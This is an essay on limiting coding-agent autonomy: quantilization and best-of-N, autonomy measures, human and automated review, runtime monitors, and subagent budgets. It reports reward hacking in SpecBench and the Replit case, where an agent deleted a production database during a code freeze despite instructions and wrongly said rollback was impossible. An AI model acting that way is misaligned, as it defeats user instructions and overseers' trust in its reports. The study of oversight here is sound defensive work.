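This penalty gives a much weaker guarantee than a quantilizer. Suppose the reference model produces a destructive patch once in a million tries, and a flawed reward scores that patch 10 points above all the others. With λ = 1, the patch's weight rises by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the new model produces it about 2% of the time. With λ = 0.5, the factor is e²⁰, and the new model produces it more than 99% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would produce it at most 0.01% of the time, however large the reward.

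KL divergence measures an average, so a rare output can become thousands of times more likely without adding much to it. In the example with λ = 1, the divergence is only 0.28 bits, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is 6.6 bits from its base distribution. A developer who used a reference penalty as a safety limit would also have to check the largest increases in probability.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the most reward this kind of training can gain is λ times the sum of the KL divergences from the new model to the reference and from the reference to the new model. The paper also proves that real performance moves further from the ideal as the errors in the reward grow and the penalty shrinks. In its experiments, best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to the best achievable trade-off between reward and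 KL divergence. Best-of-N also keeps the ceiling of N times the base risk, so a designer may be able to have that ceiling while giving up little reward for the same KL divergence.

A ceiling of N times the base risk is useful only against rare harms. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that best-of-N can lead to reward hacking when the reward is accurate only for the model's typical answers, because a larger N produces more atypical ones. It proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that look unusual for the model. This makes the search within the N samples milder, in addition to the limit on their number.

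*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents in which, at every turn, one language model proposes N actions and another selects one. The method is meant to improve performance, and the paper examines whether an ordinary language model judges actions well enough for that. As a form of mild optimization, the method has the same weakness as any repeated quantilizer. With N = 8, a harmful single action becomes at most 8 times as likely as it would be without selection, but a harmful sequence of 40 actions could become up to 8⁴⁰ times as likely.

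Coding experiments provide direct evidence that optimizing a flawed score harder makes matters worse. *SpecBench* (2026) had models improve programs over many rounds, using public tests as the score and private tests to measure real quality. Reward hacking was common, and the gap between public and private results widened with more rounds. Having the models critique their own previous work helped only under narrow conditions on one of the two benchmarks and gave no consistent benefit on the other. Stopping earlier would have limited the gap, but these experiments don't compare a quantilizer with a maximizer.

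### How much performance to give up

Limiting optimization can greatly reduce performance. If people would try the best solution to a problem only once in ten million attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in ten million to find it reliably, which raises its ceiling on hidden harm to ten million times the human level. Many of the results people most want from advanced AI are solutions humans rarely or never find. For routine work, such as repairing a failing test, the best 1% of what a developer might write is probably good enough, so the limit should reduce performance only slightly.

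*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. The argument rests on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimizes for it. No training objective captures its developers' intentions perfectly, and no trained model satisfies its objective perfectly. The paper argues that strong enough optimization will probably turn these small gaps into serious failures, and that nobody can tell in advance how much optimization is too much.

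In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model an agent that pursues a fixed objective defined by outcomes, and give conditions under which it causes a catastrophe if it is sufficiently capable. Under these conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. An agent that acted at random would struggle even to get a change accepted, so it could do little damage, while a superintelligent one could find disastrous ways to score well on outages and simulation tests.

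Much then depends on whether a designer can find the right amount of optimization. One could start with q = 1, lower it gradually, and watch private tests like those in *SpecBench* to see when real quality stops improving. This should work for failures that appear gradually and that the company can undo. *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering q will seem to improve performance while the risk rises, and that failure may then come suddenly. If an agent begins to work against its overseers only once its search is powerful enough to find a way, tests at higher values of q won't reveal the problem.

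## Comparing the measures on one agent

A mild optimizer can still work for days without anyone looking at what it does, so an agent can score low on one measure and high on another. Six hypothetical designs of the coding agent show how much scores can differ between measures. All six have permission to edit the repository, run tests and deploy to production, and must fix the same failing test.

- The reviewed rewriter replaces the whole refund module because the developer told it to. The developer approves every edit and the deployment.
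- The free-runner works alone and deploys the result.
- The one-line fixer also works alone, but with a heavy penalty on impact.
- The patient sampler draws ten complete fixes from a model that imitates developers, tests them for three days and deploys the best one.
- The short-sighted agent learned from rewards for single steps. Nobody looks at its work, even afterwards.
- The script-follower carries out 40 steps that the developer wrote in advance.

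The numbers in the table are invented too.

| Design | Autonomy level | Longest unreviewed run (steps) | Planning horizon (steps) | What the agent decides | Functions changed, of 100 | Limit on how much likelier a rare harm can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed rewriter | A2 | 5 | 40 | How | 60 | None |
| Free-runner | A3 | 40 | 40 | What and how | 6 | None |
| One-line fixer | A3 | 25 | 50 | What and how | 1 | None |
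| Patient sampler | A3 | 3,000 | 300 | What and how | 3 | 10 times |
| Short-sighted agent | A3 | 40, still open | 1 | What and how | 9 | None |
| Script-follower | A3 | 40 | 0 | Neither | 2 | 1 time |

The levels are Shajari's. The rewriter is at A2 because its deployment waits for a person, and the other five deploy alone.

The developer sees the rewriter's work at least every 5 steps. The free-runner and the script-follower each take 40 steps before the developer looks at the finished fix, while the one-line fixer takes 25 because it makes fewer edits. The sampler takes 300 steps on each of its ten fixes. No review ever ends the short-sighted agent's run.

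The rewriter and the free-runner choose each step for its effect on the deployed code, up to 40 steps away. The one-line fixer looks 50 steps ahead because its penalty has to cover harm that appears after deployment. The sampler compares fixes by how they perform over 300 steps of testing. The short-sighted agent considers only the current step, and the script-follower doesn't choose steps based on their consequences.

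The agents differ in freedom of choice. The developer decided what the rewriter would build but let it work out how. The script specifies both what to build and how. The other four agents received only the failing test, so they decide both themselves.

Impact is the number of functions in the payment service that behave differently after the agent has acted. The rewriter changes 60 because it replaces a module. The free-runner tidies some neighbouring code, which the one-line fixer's penalty discourages. The sampler's fixes resemble developers' fixes, which are mostly small. The short-sighted agent patches each error as it appears, so it touches more code than it needs to. The script contains a small planned fix. The count is crude because it treats all functions equally, even though one might handle every refund.

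The last column gives the strength of optimization. The sampler's limit is ten times because it chooses from ten samples. The script-follower doesn't search at all, so its risk is the same as the developer's. The remaining four search for the highest score without such a limit. Reviews may stop a bad rewrite, but they don't weaken the rewriter's search. The short-sighted agent searches just as hard within its single step.

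The rewriter is the least autonomous agent that still makes decisions, as measured by its level and its reviews, yet one approved deployment changes more than all the other designs do combined. In a similar case, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* compares an agent that can earn revenue alone with one that needs a person's simple approval to do so, and concludes that the two carry similar risks.

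### Least agency as a choice between designs

OWASP's rule of least agency becomes a definite problem once someone picks a measure and a standard. Among designs with the same permissions, choose the design d that has

the smallest A(d), provided that S(d) ≥ T

where A is the chosen measure of autonomy, S is the share of jobs the design completes correctly, and T is the required share. Suppose the rewriter succeeds in 96% of jobs, the free-runner in 93%, the sampler in 91%, the one-line fixer in 88% and the short-sighted agent in 86%. The script-follower succeeds in only 40%, because its script fits only failures that the developer foresaw.

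| Measure to minimize | Best design if T is 85% | Best design if T is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy level | Reviewed rewriter | Reviewed rewriter |
| Longest unreviewed run | Reviewed rewriter | Reviewed rewriter |
| Planning horizon | Short-sighted agent | Rewriter or free-runner |
| Freedom of choice | Reviewed rewriter | Reviewed rewriter |
| Impact | One-line fixer | Patient sampler |
| Strength of optimization | Patient sampler | Patient sampler |

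At 85%, four different designs count as "least" depending on the measure, so a company's claim that it follows the rule means little unless the company names its measure.

Lowering one measure can also raise another. If the developer has been reviewing the free-runner every 5 steps and replaces the reviews with a heavy impact penalty, the agent becomes the one-line fixer. The fix shrinks from 6 functions to 1, but the longest unreviewed run grows from 5 steps to 25 and the planning horizon from 40 to 50. The sampler's mild search has a similar side effect, since testing ten fixes takes more steps than testing one. Reviews can increase impact, because a developer who expects to check everything may feel safe ordering a rewrite.

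Adding the six measures together would require weights, such as how many changed functions count as much as one unreviewed step, and there is no obvious way to set them. Capping some measures and minimizing another is easier to defend. With a cap of 10 changed functions and T at 85%, the one-line fixer has the shortest unreviewed run among the designs.

Least agency means finding the most human involvement compatible with T, whereas the assisted evaluation in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* finds the least. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) aims for a point between the two. It defines the best degree of human involvement as the one that maximizes a system's overall utility, which depends on the value of each success, the success rate, the cost of people's time and the cost of errors. It predicts that this degree will fall as AI improves.

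If reviews took no time or effort and always helped, least agency would usually mean a person approving every step. Whether it does in practice depends on how S changes as people get more involved.

### When human involvement raises success

*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied human involvement while keeping the tasks the same. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the success rate on 115 coding tasks was 39.1% with no human, 52.2% with the human as an equal partner and 63.5% with the human in the lead. On 30 research tasks, the rates were 13.3%, 66.7% and 70.0%. GPT-4.1 also simulated the human. The simulated user often held information that the agent lacked, so much of the gain probably came from that information and little from checking. All the agents in the study are now far behind the best models.

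Wu and colleagues also tested different kinds of human involvement separately. When the agent was missing facts, it completed 48% of the tasks it had failed alone if it could ask questions, compared with 33% if the human could only authorize or veto actions. But on 35 tasks with protected actions, letting the human authorize or veto actions prevented every unauthorized action, while questions alone prevented them in only 51% of tasks. A developer who only approves or rejects actions may therefore stop a bad deployment without doing much to help the agent find the right fix.

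People's recollections of real work suggest the same thing. In *Atria Dawn* (2026), participants recalled the most consequential difficulty in each of 588 tasks. Human intervention got the work moving again in 76.0% of the tasks, and the agent recovered alone in 23.0%. People mostly added context or clarified requirements (35.2%), or diagnosed the problem or changed the method (34.7%). They took over the work in 0.7%. These recollections would omit difficulties that an agent solved without anyone noticing.

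Human takeovers can help a weak agent substantially. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), they raised one model's success rate on a set of tasks in a code editor from 6.7% to 66.7% and cut the average number of steps from 44.6 to 12.5. Letting the agents ask for help made little difference because they rarely asked.

*Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that could call on a human only after a set number of failures. On a hard game task, making a stone pickaxe, raising that number from one to three cut the human's share of the work from nearly 30% to 10%, but raising it further made success fall sharply. On an easier task, making a wooden sword, success stayed at 100% with the number set as high as five. So the same agent can meet a given standard with more autonomy on some tasks than on others.

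### When it makes results worse

More human involvement caused some tasks in *HAS-Bench* to fail, even though average scores rose. When the human went from equal partner to leader, 27 coding and research tasks changed from failure to success and 13 changed from success to failure. Wu and colleagues attribute the losses to human input that came too early, repeated what the agent already knew or distracted it. On 31 airline-booking tasks, GPT-4.1 did worse with a human as an equal partner than alone (9.7% against 16.1%), a difference of only two tasks.

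Adding a reviewer can lower an agent's score on tasks it already does well. *TeamBench* (2026) compared a lone AI agent with a team of AI agents that included a planner and a verifier. On the 20% of tasks where the lone agent did worst, the team scored 15.7 points higher. On the 60% where the lone agent did best, the team scored 6.8 to 10.1 points lower, because the verifier could redirect or overwrite work that would have passed. A human reviewer might make the same mistake, but the experiment didn't include any human reviewers.

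*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which humans and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. In one example, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%, because people were poor at judging when to trust the AI. Most of these losses came in tasks that involved making decisions, so the result is relevant to a developer who has to accept or reject a fix.

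### Time spent and time saved

Checking an agent's work during a task can save more time than it takes. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, had 48 people supervise a scripted agent on shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Checking at planned points took 229 seconds per task on average, compared with 265 seconds for checking only at the end, a saving of 13.54%. The planned checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so the checks would save less time with an agent that seldom fails.

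Zhou and colleagues calculate where the checks should go. For each possible next check, they add the time it takes to the expected time for finding an error, correcting it and redoing the work, then choose the cheapest schedule by working backwards from the last step. A rougher version shows what matters. If errors are rare and equally likely at every step, and finding them takes no time, the quickest spacing is about

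√(2c / (e·r)) steps

where c is the time for one review, e is the chance of an error at each step, and r is the time to redo a step. For the invented coding agent, with two-minute reviews, half-minute steps and a 1% chance of error, that is one review every 28 steps. At a 4% chance of error it is one every 14. The formula puts no price on harm, so it would happily let the agent deploy between reviews. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

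### How many mistakes reviewers catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode, an automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

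Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on code they cared about. But its records of real use suggest that people are inattentive outside experiments too, since users approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, however, so they seem to read some of what they are asked to approve. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant approvals fail but points out that the automated check would still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

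*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, so autonomy rose a great deal as measured by unreviewed runs. But among sessions that a safety system had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who they were and what they were working on.

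*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that an agent can ask for too many approvals because reviewers tire, and finds that safety peaks when they review some but not all actions. Reviewers also disagree about what is risky. When people labelled 125 actions by hand, their agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52.

People do better in short sessions with plain descriptions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those asked to approve or reject all 18 blocked 59.6% of the overreach and spent 142 seconds on supervision. Those asked about only the ten actions that a model had flagged, which included all seven overreaches, blocked 53.9% and spent 120 seconds.

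A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked only 39.6% of overreaches. They mostly chose "ask me", then approved two-thirds of the overreaches they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that had to approve every action. Yan couldn't establish why they approved more. All three groups reported feeling firmly in control.

These results favour a few reviews at points where a person can add something or prevent serious harm. Such points may be rare. In Anthropic's sample of API tool calls, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and Vorwerck quotes an engineer who goes back to checking each call by hand for such work.

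For the invented coding agent, this could mean that the developer approves a plan after step 2 and the deployment before step 40. The longest unreviewed run would be 37 steps, almost as long as the free-runner's. An agent that asked permission for every command would look far less autonomous by that measure, but by the fiftieth prompt of the day, the developer might approve whatever it proposed.

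## What can be enforced by watching an agent's actions

If the company settles on two reviews, one of the plan and one before the deployment, something has to make the agent stop for them. The prompt can tell it to stop, but the model may misread or forget the instruction. The harness is more dependable because tool calls pass through it and it can refuse to carry them out. But it can base that decision only on the steps the agent has taken so far and the one it proposes next, and some limits can't be checked from those steps.

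### Rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it follows a program's steps and halts the program before a step that would break a rule. The monitor has no information about what the program will do later or might have done instead. It can therefore enforce a rule only if three conditions hold:

- The rule judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
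- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Any run that breaks the rule does so at a definite step.

Computer scientists call a rule like this a safety property. It requires that a specified "bad thing" never happen, whether or not that thing is dangerous.

Ordinary access control is a safety property, because a single forbidden operation breaks it. Many rules about the order of steps are also safety properties. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and in the second it rejects every attempt to send. For the invented coding agent, the states could be "approved" and "not approved". The developer's approval moves the monitor to "approved", any new edit moves it back, and the agent can deploy only in the approved state. *VIGIL* (2026) enforces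 rules of this form on agents, such as one that allows an action only after a specific check.

A cap on the unreviewed run is also a safety property. The harness counts each step and resets the count to zero at each review. With a cap of 10, it holds the eleventh step until a person has reviewed the work.

A rule that someone must review every deployment afterwards is not a safety property, because however long a deployment has waited, the review could still come. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) similarly proves that a gate that checks an agent's tool calls before they happen can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The gate can't take back a payment that has gone out, and blocking the payment would also stop runs in which the confirmation would have come. A harness could instead block a second deployment until someone has reviewed the first.

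Deadlines cause a related problem because stopping a program doesn't stop time from passing. Schneider shows that a monitor can't guarantee a program access to a resource within a set number of seconds, although it can if the limit is counted in steps. Similarly, a harness can't make a person review the work within ten minutes, but it can block new steps after ten minutes without a review.

### Limits that need more than one run

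*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) extends the theory to rules about sets of runs, called hyperproperties. One example is a rule that a system's mean response time over all its runs must stay below one second. A slow run doesn't break this rule if enough other runs are fast. Similarly, if a company wants its agents' unreviewed runs to average under 10 steps over a year, a single run of 40 steps doesn't show that the limit has been broken. The harness can guarantee the average by capping every unreviewed run at 9 steps, but this also stops some long runs that the average would have allowed.

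Freedom of choice is a property of many runs too. Conditional entropy depends on how often an agent picks each tool in the same situation, so no single run can violate a 1-bit limit on it. Xu (2026) shows in *The Oversight Gap* that when a system's outputs are random, the number of repeat runs needed to detect a difference of size ε grows as 1/ε². Detecting a difference half as large therefore takes about four times as many runs.

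A cruder limit, such as allowing the agent at most two different tools in any given situation, is easier to check. If three runs with the same history use three different tools, the rule has been broken, and no further runs can change that. Clarkson and Schneider call such a rule k-safety, where k is the largest number of runs needed to show a violation, here three. A harness that kept records of earlier runs could refuse the third tool, though it would seldom need to because identical histories are rare. A simpler harness could remove the agent's freedom altogether by accepting only the next step of a fixed plan.

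Impact raises a different difficulty because it is mostly measured against something that didn't happen. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) describes a monitor that compares observed runs with runs it constructs from the specification. This works if someone can specify the alternative runs precisely, which nobody could do for a payment service with many customers. *ProbGuard* (2025) learns a simplified model of an agent's behaviour from past runs. It uses the model to estimate the probability that the current run will stay safe and raises an alert if that probability falls too low, so the alerts are only as reliable as the model.

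The harness can enforce a substitute rule that needs no model, such as refusing any deployment that changes more than 10 functions. However, a small change can still do a lot of harm.

An agent's planning horizon may be undetectable even from a complete set of runs, since two agents can make the same edit for different reasons. Training on approval from an overseer who thinks ahead could even make a short-sighted agent behave like a far-sighted one in every situation. Comparing many runs may give clues about the horizon, but there is no single step a harness could block to limit it.

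Quantilization can't be detected from one run either, because a quantilizer, an imitator and a maximizer could all submit the same patch and differ in how likely they were to do so. But an operator who controls the sampling can limit those probabilities, for example by letting a stronger model choose only among ten patches the harness has drawn from the trusted model. The harness can also cap the number of such choices in one job. With three, a harmful sequence can become at most 1,000 times as likely as under the trusted model.

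| Limit | What would show a violation | What the harness can do |
|---|---|---|
| Standing permission | One forbidden call | Refuse the call |
| Approval before deployment (A2) | A deployment with no current approval | Hold the deployment |
| Longest unreviewed run | One step past the cap | Hold the step |
| Average unreviewed run | The average over all runs | Cap every run instead |
| Freedom of choice | Different choices in repeated runs | Accept only a fixed plan |
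| Impact | Comparison with a world without the action | Cap the changes it can count |
| Planning horizon | Possibly nothing in the actions | Nothing directly |
| Quantilization | The probabilities behind the choice | Do the sampling itself |

### Gates and fixed plans

Schneider's result assumes that the monitor receives every relevant step, that the program can't alter the monitor, and that the monitor can stop the program. The coding agent can edit the repository, so the approval rule should be stored outside it. The rule also has to cover every route to production. If saving code to a certain branch triggers an automatic deployment, a gate on the "deploy" command alone isn't enough.

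The monitor also needs a detailed enough record. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested monitors on recorded runs and found that the monitors' value depended as much on what the records contained as on what the rule language could express. For example, a monitor can't enforce a cap on changed files if the harness records only that the agent ran a script.

An approval can become outdated before the action takes effect. Shajari describes a trading order that the system approves and places in a queue. While the order waits, market conditions change and the agent's trading limit shrinks, but a program that treats the order as already approved would still send it. Shajari's system numbers each version of the agent's authority and rejects orders approved under an earlier version. The coding agent's approval needs a similar check. Otherwise, the developer could approve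 at step 38, the agent could edit again at step 39, and the unreviewed edit would go out at step 40.

Software for building such gates is widely available. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* explains that developers can attach their own code, called hooks, to intercept and block an agent's tool calls. Claude also has a plan mode, in which it explores the code and proposes changes but can't edit a file without approval.

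Once the developer has approved a plan, the harness can enforce it strictly or loosely. Strict enforcement allows only an exact list of calls in order, which turns the agent into the script-follower and makes it fail whenever something unexpected happens. Loose enforcement might allow any edit to the two files named in the plan and hold an edit to any other file until the developer agrees. The agent can then work out the details while the developer controls the scope.

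Developers can sometimes prove in advance what a set of rules will prevent. *Tether* (2026) uses a language model to write proofs that a policy keeps certain guarantees over runs of any length, and the proof checker Lean verifies the proofs. Its benchmark policy has 24 rules, enough that a person could miss how some of them interact. Ray shows that for a sufficiently expressive rule language, no program can always determine whether a set of rules would ever block anything. A program can always determine this for a more limited language that still covers spending caps, quotas and revoked access.

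Even a correct rule for each step may not make the whole job safe. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found that no current system reliably bridges the gap between safe steps and a safe job at scale. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send it. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so a monitor can detect the problem only if it has recorded where the file's contents came from. The paper's monitor tracks this and detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it also blocked what it detected, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

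### Budgets that count subagents together

A budget stops a run after a set number of steps, amount of money or length of time. Anthropic's toolkit can cap turns and spending, but sets no limit on either by default. A turn in this toolkit is one round trip between the model and its tools and can contain several tool calls, so a cap of 10 turns may allow well over 10 actions.

A budget can fail to limit a run's total steps if each subagent gets its own. Suppose the coding agent has a cap of 40 steps and starts four subagents with the same cap. The five agents can then take 200 steps in total. If each subagent starts four more, the total reaches 840, although no agent has exceeded its cap. Docker's *Budget*, a guide to the company's agent software, gives this as the reason all the agents in a run share one budget.

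The alternative is to divide the budget. In *Concordat* (2026), an agent that hands over work also hands over part of its own budget. The coding agent might keep 10 of its 40 steps and give 10 to each of three subagents. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that total use stays within the original budget, however many layers of subagents there are, as long as each agent's own use plus the budgets it gives away never exceeds what it received. A shared budget is more flexible, but one stuck subagent can use it all up.

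The proof depends on details that are easy to get wrong. An early version of Concordat accepted negative amounts, so an agent with 40 steps could give a subagent −10 and end up with 50. The next version fixed this.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) applies the same principle to a budget that also limits irreversible effects and how many times agents can pass work on. Each limit can only shrink from one agent to the next. These limits suit the coding agent better than a budget in dollars, because a deployment costs almost nothing to run.

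A cap on unreviewed steps should likewise count the steps of all the agents together, and a review of one subagent's work shouldn't reset the count for the others. If the count is at 9 out of 10 and four subagents each start a step at once, the total reaches 13 unless the harness reserves a slot under the cap for each step before it starts. Docker checks its budgets only between turns, so a run can exceed its budget by whatever the current turn uses. The excess hardly matters for spending, but it does matter if that turn includes the deployment.

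The operator also has to decide what counts as one run. Docker's budget covers a whole session and resets for the next one. In Anthropic's toolkit, clearing the conversation resets the spending budget, and when someone resumes an old session, earlier spending doesn't count towards the new cap. These are reasonable ways to control costs, but a count of unreviewed steps should reset only when someone has reviewed the work.

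### What an approval shows

A gate can guarantee that nothing deploys until someone clicks "approve", but it can't guarantee that the person understood the request. Evidence from 2026 suggests that people often don't. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, an automated check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the check had allowed.

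Many users also remove the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval. It found that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 the approval prompt was uninformative, for instance because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often review works.

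Better prompts help, but they take more time. Hossain and colleagues had 80 unpaid volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
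| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising that information may have helped further, but the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. A developer who answered 100 such prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on them, compared with 27 minutes for the short descriptions.

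Careless approvals can also lead to wider permissions. Some tools let a user approve a whole type of action for the rest of a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A harness that required fewer approvals after a user had granted enough of them could therefore give an agent more autonomy because the user was tired.

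### Automatic reviewers

An automatic reviewer doesn't get tired, but it makes mistakes. The harness can count ten steps with certainty, whereas deciding whether a command is dangerous takes judgement, and Ray shows that a gate relying on a fallible judge can have only a statistical guarantee.

That guarantee gets harder to provide as runs get longer. One of Ray's methods divides the acceptable risk for a run by its number of steps. To keep the risk for a 40-step run below 5%, the reviewer could miss no more than 0.125% of violations. Calibrating on whole runs avoids this division, but each example must then be a whole run.

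Ray also calibrated 23 AI judges on 97 legitimate tasks and 35 harmful instructions. With a target miss rate of 5%, the method made every judge block everything, because only half of the 35 harmful instructions were used for calibration, too few to certify a miss rate below about 5.3%. With a target of 10%, one judge missed 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the legitimate tasks.

A reviewer's error rate on fixed examples also doesn't show how it will perform in use, because an agent may try something else after a refusal. Anthropic's auto mode partly addresses this by going back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. This rule is a safety property that the harness can enforce exactly, even though the reviewer can misjudge individual actions.

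### Autonomy limits as permissions that depend on history

An enforced limit on autonomy is a permission that depends on what happened earlier in the run. The asking version of the coding agent may deploy only if the developer has approved the current code, while the free-running version may deploy at any time. A cap of 10 unreviewed steps permits the next step only if someone has reviewed at least one of the last 10.

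One could conclude that autonomy was never separate from permission. Basin et al. (2012) count history-based access control among the rules that Schneider's monitors can enforce, so the idea of permissions that depend on past actions is much older than AI agents. Schneider sees richer rules of this kind as a way to apply least privilege more precisely. His framework can use the same terms to describe changing a program's access rights and using them, and he sees no value in forcing a distinction between the two. Least agency would then be least privilege with better rules. Shajari's system partly takes this approach by listing the autonomy level alongside the permissions.

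But a single rule can determine two quantities. One is the set of actions the rule allows after at least one possible history. For both versions of the coding agent, that set is edit, test and deploy. The other is the longest stretch of steps the rule allows without involving a person, which is a few steps for the asking version and unlimited for the free-running one. An agent that can only read files but never has to ask has a smaller set of actions and an unlimited stretch. Either quantity can change without the other changing. The set of actions limits what a mistake can damage, and the stretch limits how long the mistake can go unnoticed.

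The reviewer's identity is another reason to distinguish autonomy from permissions. The harness receives only a signal that a change has been approved. If the company gives the job of approving changes to a second AI, the coding agent starts to run without any human review, even though the rule can stay unchanged. The company could add human approval to the permission by requiring the signal to come from a person's login. It couldn't enforce attention this way, because a developer who reads every change sends the same signal as one who approves without looking.

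The harness can enforce limits on both permissions and autonomy with the same monitor, but the two remain distinct. A description of the agent should therefore give its permitted actions, the longest stretch it may run without review, and who reviews it.

A rule also sets only an upper limit on autonomy. Suppose two coding agents may each take 40 steps without review. One stops at step 3 to ask how the service should round refunds, while the other guesses and continues to step 40. Both have the same permissions, even if those permissions can depend on past actions, but the agent that asked acted with less autonomy.

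## Training and instructing an agent to limit itself

When an agent stops to ask a question that the harness didn't require, it does so because of its instructions or its training. Most of its restraint about impact comes from the same two sources. Instructing an agent is quicker than training it, since a developer can write "ask before you deploy" in seconds, but the agent may not follow the instruction.

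### The Replit incident

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an events company for software entrepreneurs, was building software with a coding agent on the platform Replit. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code. On 18 July he posted on X that the agent had deleted "our entire database" during the freeze.

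SFist (2025) reports that in screenshots Lemkin shared, the agent's output acknowledged a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent also told him that the database couldn't be rolled back, but in a later post, which LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that the rollback had worked.

The agent's access rights allowed the deletion, but its instructions required a review first. Those instructions resembled those of the hypothetical coding agent that asks before acting. However, nothing in the harness blocked the deletion until Lemkin answered, so the agent ran like the version that acts without asking. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's explanation that it "panicked instead of thinking", but the model generated that text afterwards, so it is poor evidence of the cause.

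Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible" and announced an automatic separation of development databases from production ones to "prevent this categorically". Fortune (2025) reported that Replit was also developing a "planning-only" mode, in which users can work with the agent without risking live code. The first change removes a permission, the second limits what the agent can do before a person has agreed to a plan, and neither depends on the agent obeying an instruction.

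The incident proves that an instruction alone can fail completely, but one case can't show how often that happens.

### How developers train for restraint

Developers can also train a model to ask when it is unsure and to leave things outside its task alone. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, lists controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds among the ways to reduce the harm from a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's account of its approach adds that an agent with incomplete instructions should fill in the details itself while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". The agent therefore has to judge which missing details it can safely guess.

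OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training that judgement with a large and varied set of examples of how the Model Spec applies in real situations, including how an agent should use common sense when using tools. Training also penalises cheating and unauthorised actions that occur during other tasks.

The penalties are needed because rewarding only finished work teaches an agent never to ask. Suppose that in training the coding agent earns 1 for a correct fix, loses L for a wrong one, and earns c for stopping to ask. If its guess about refunds is right with probability p, guessing pays better than asking whenever

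p > (c + L) / (1 + L)

Training can give an agent 1 point for a correct guess, deduct L points for a wrong one, and give c points for not guessing. With c and L both at 0, the agent should always guess. With c at 0.5 and L at 1, it should guess only if it is more than 75% sure. This scoring works only if the training process can recognise a wrong guess. A test suite that doesn't cover refunds, for example, would miss a wrong guess about them.

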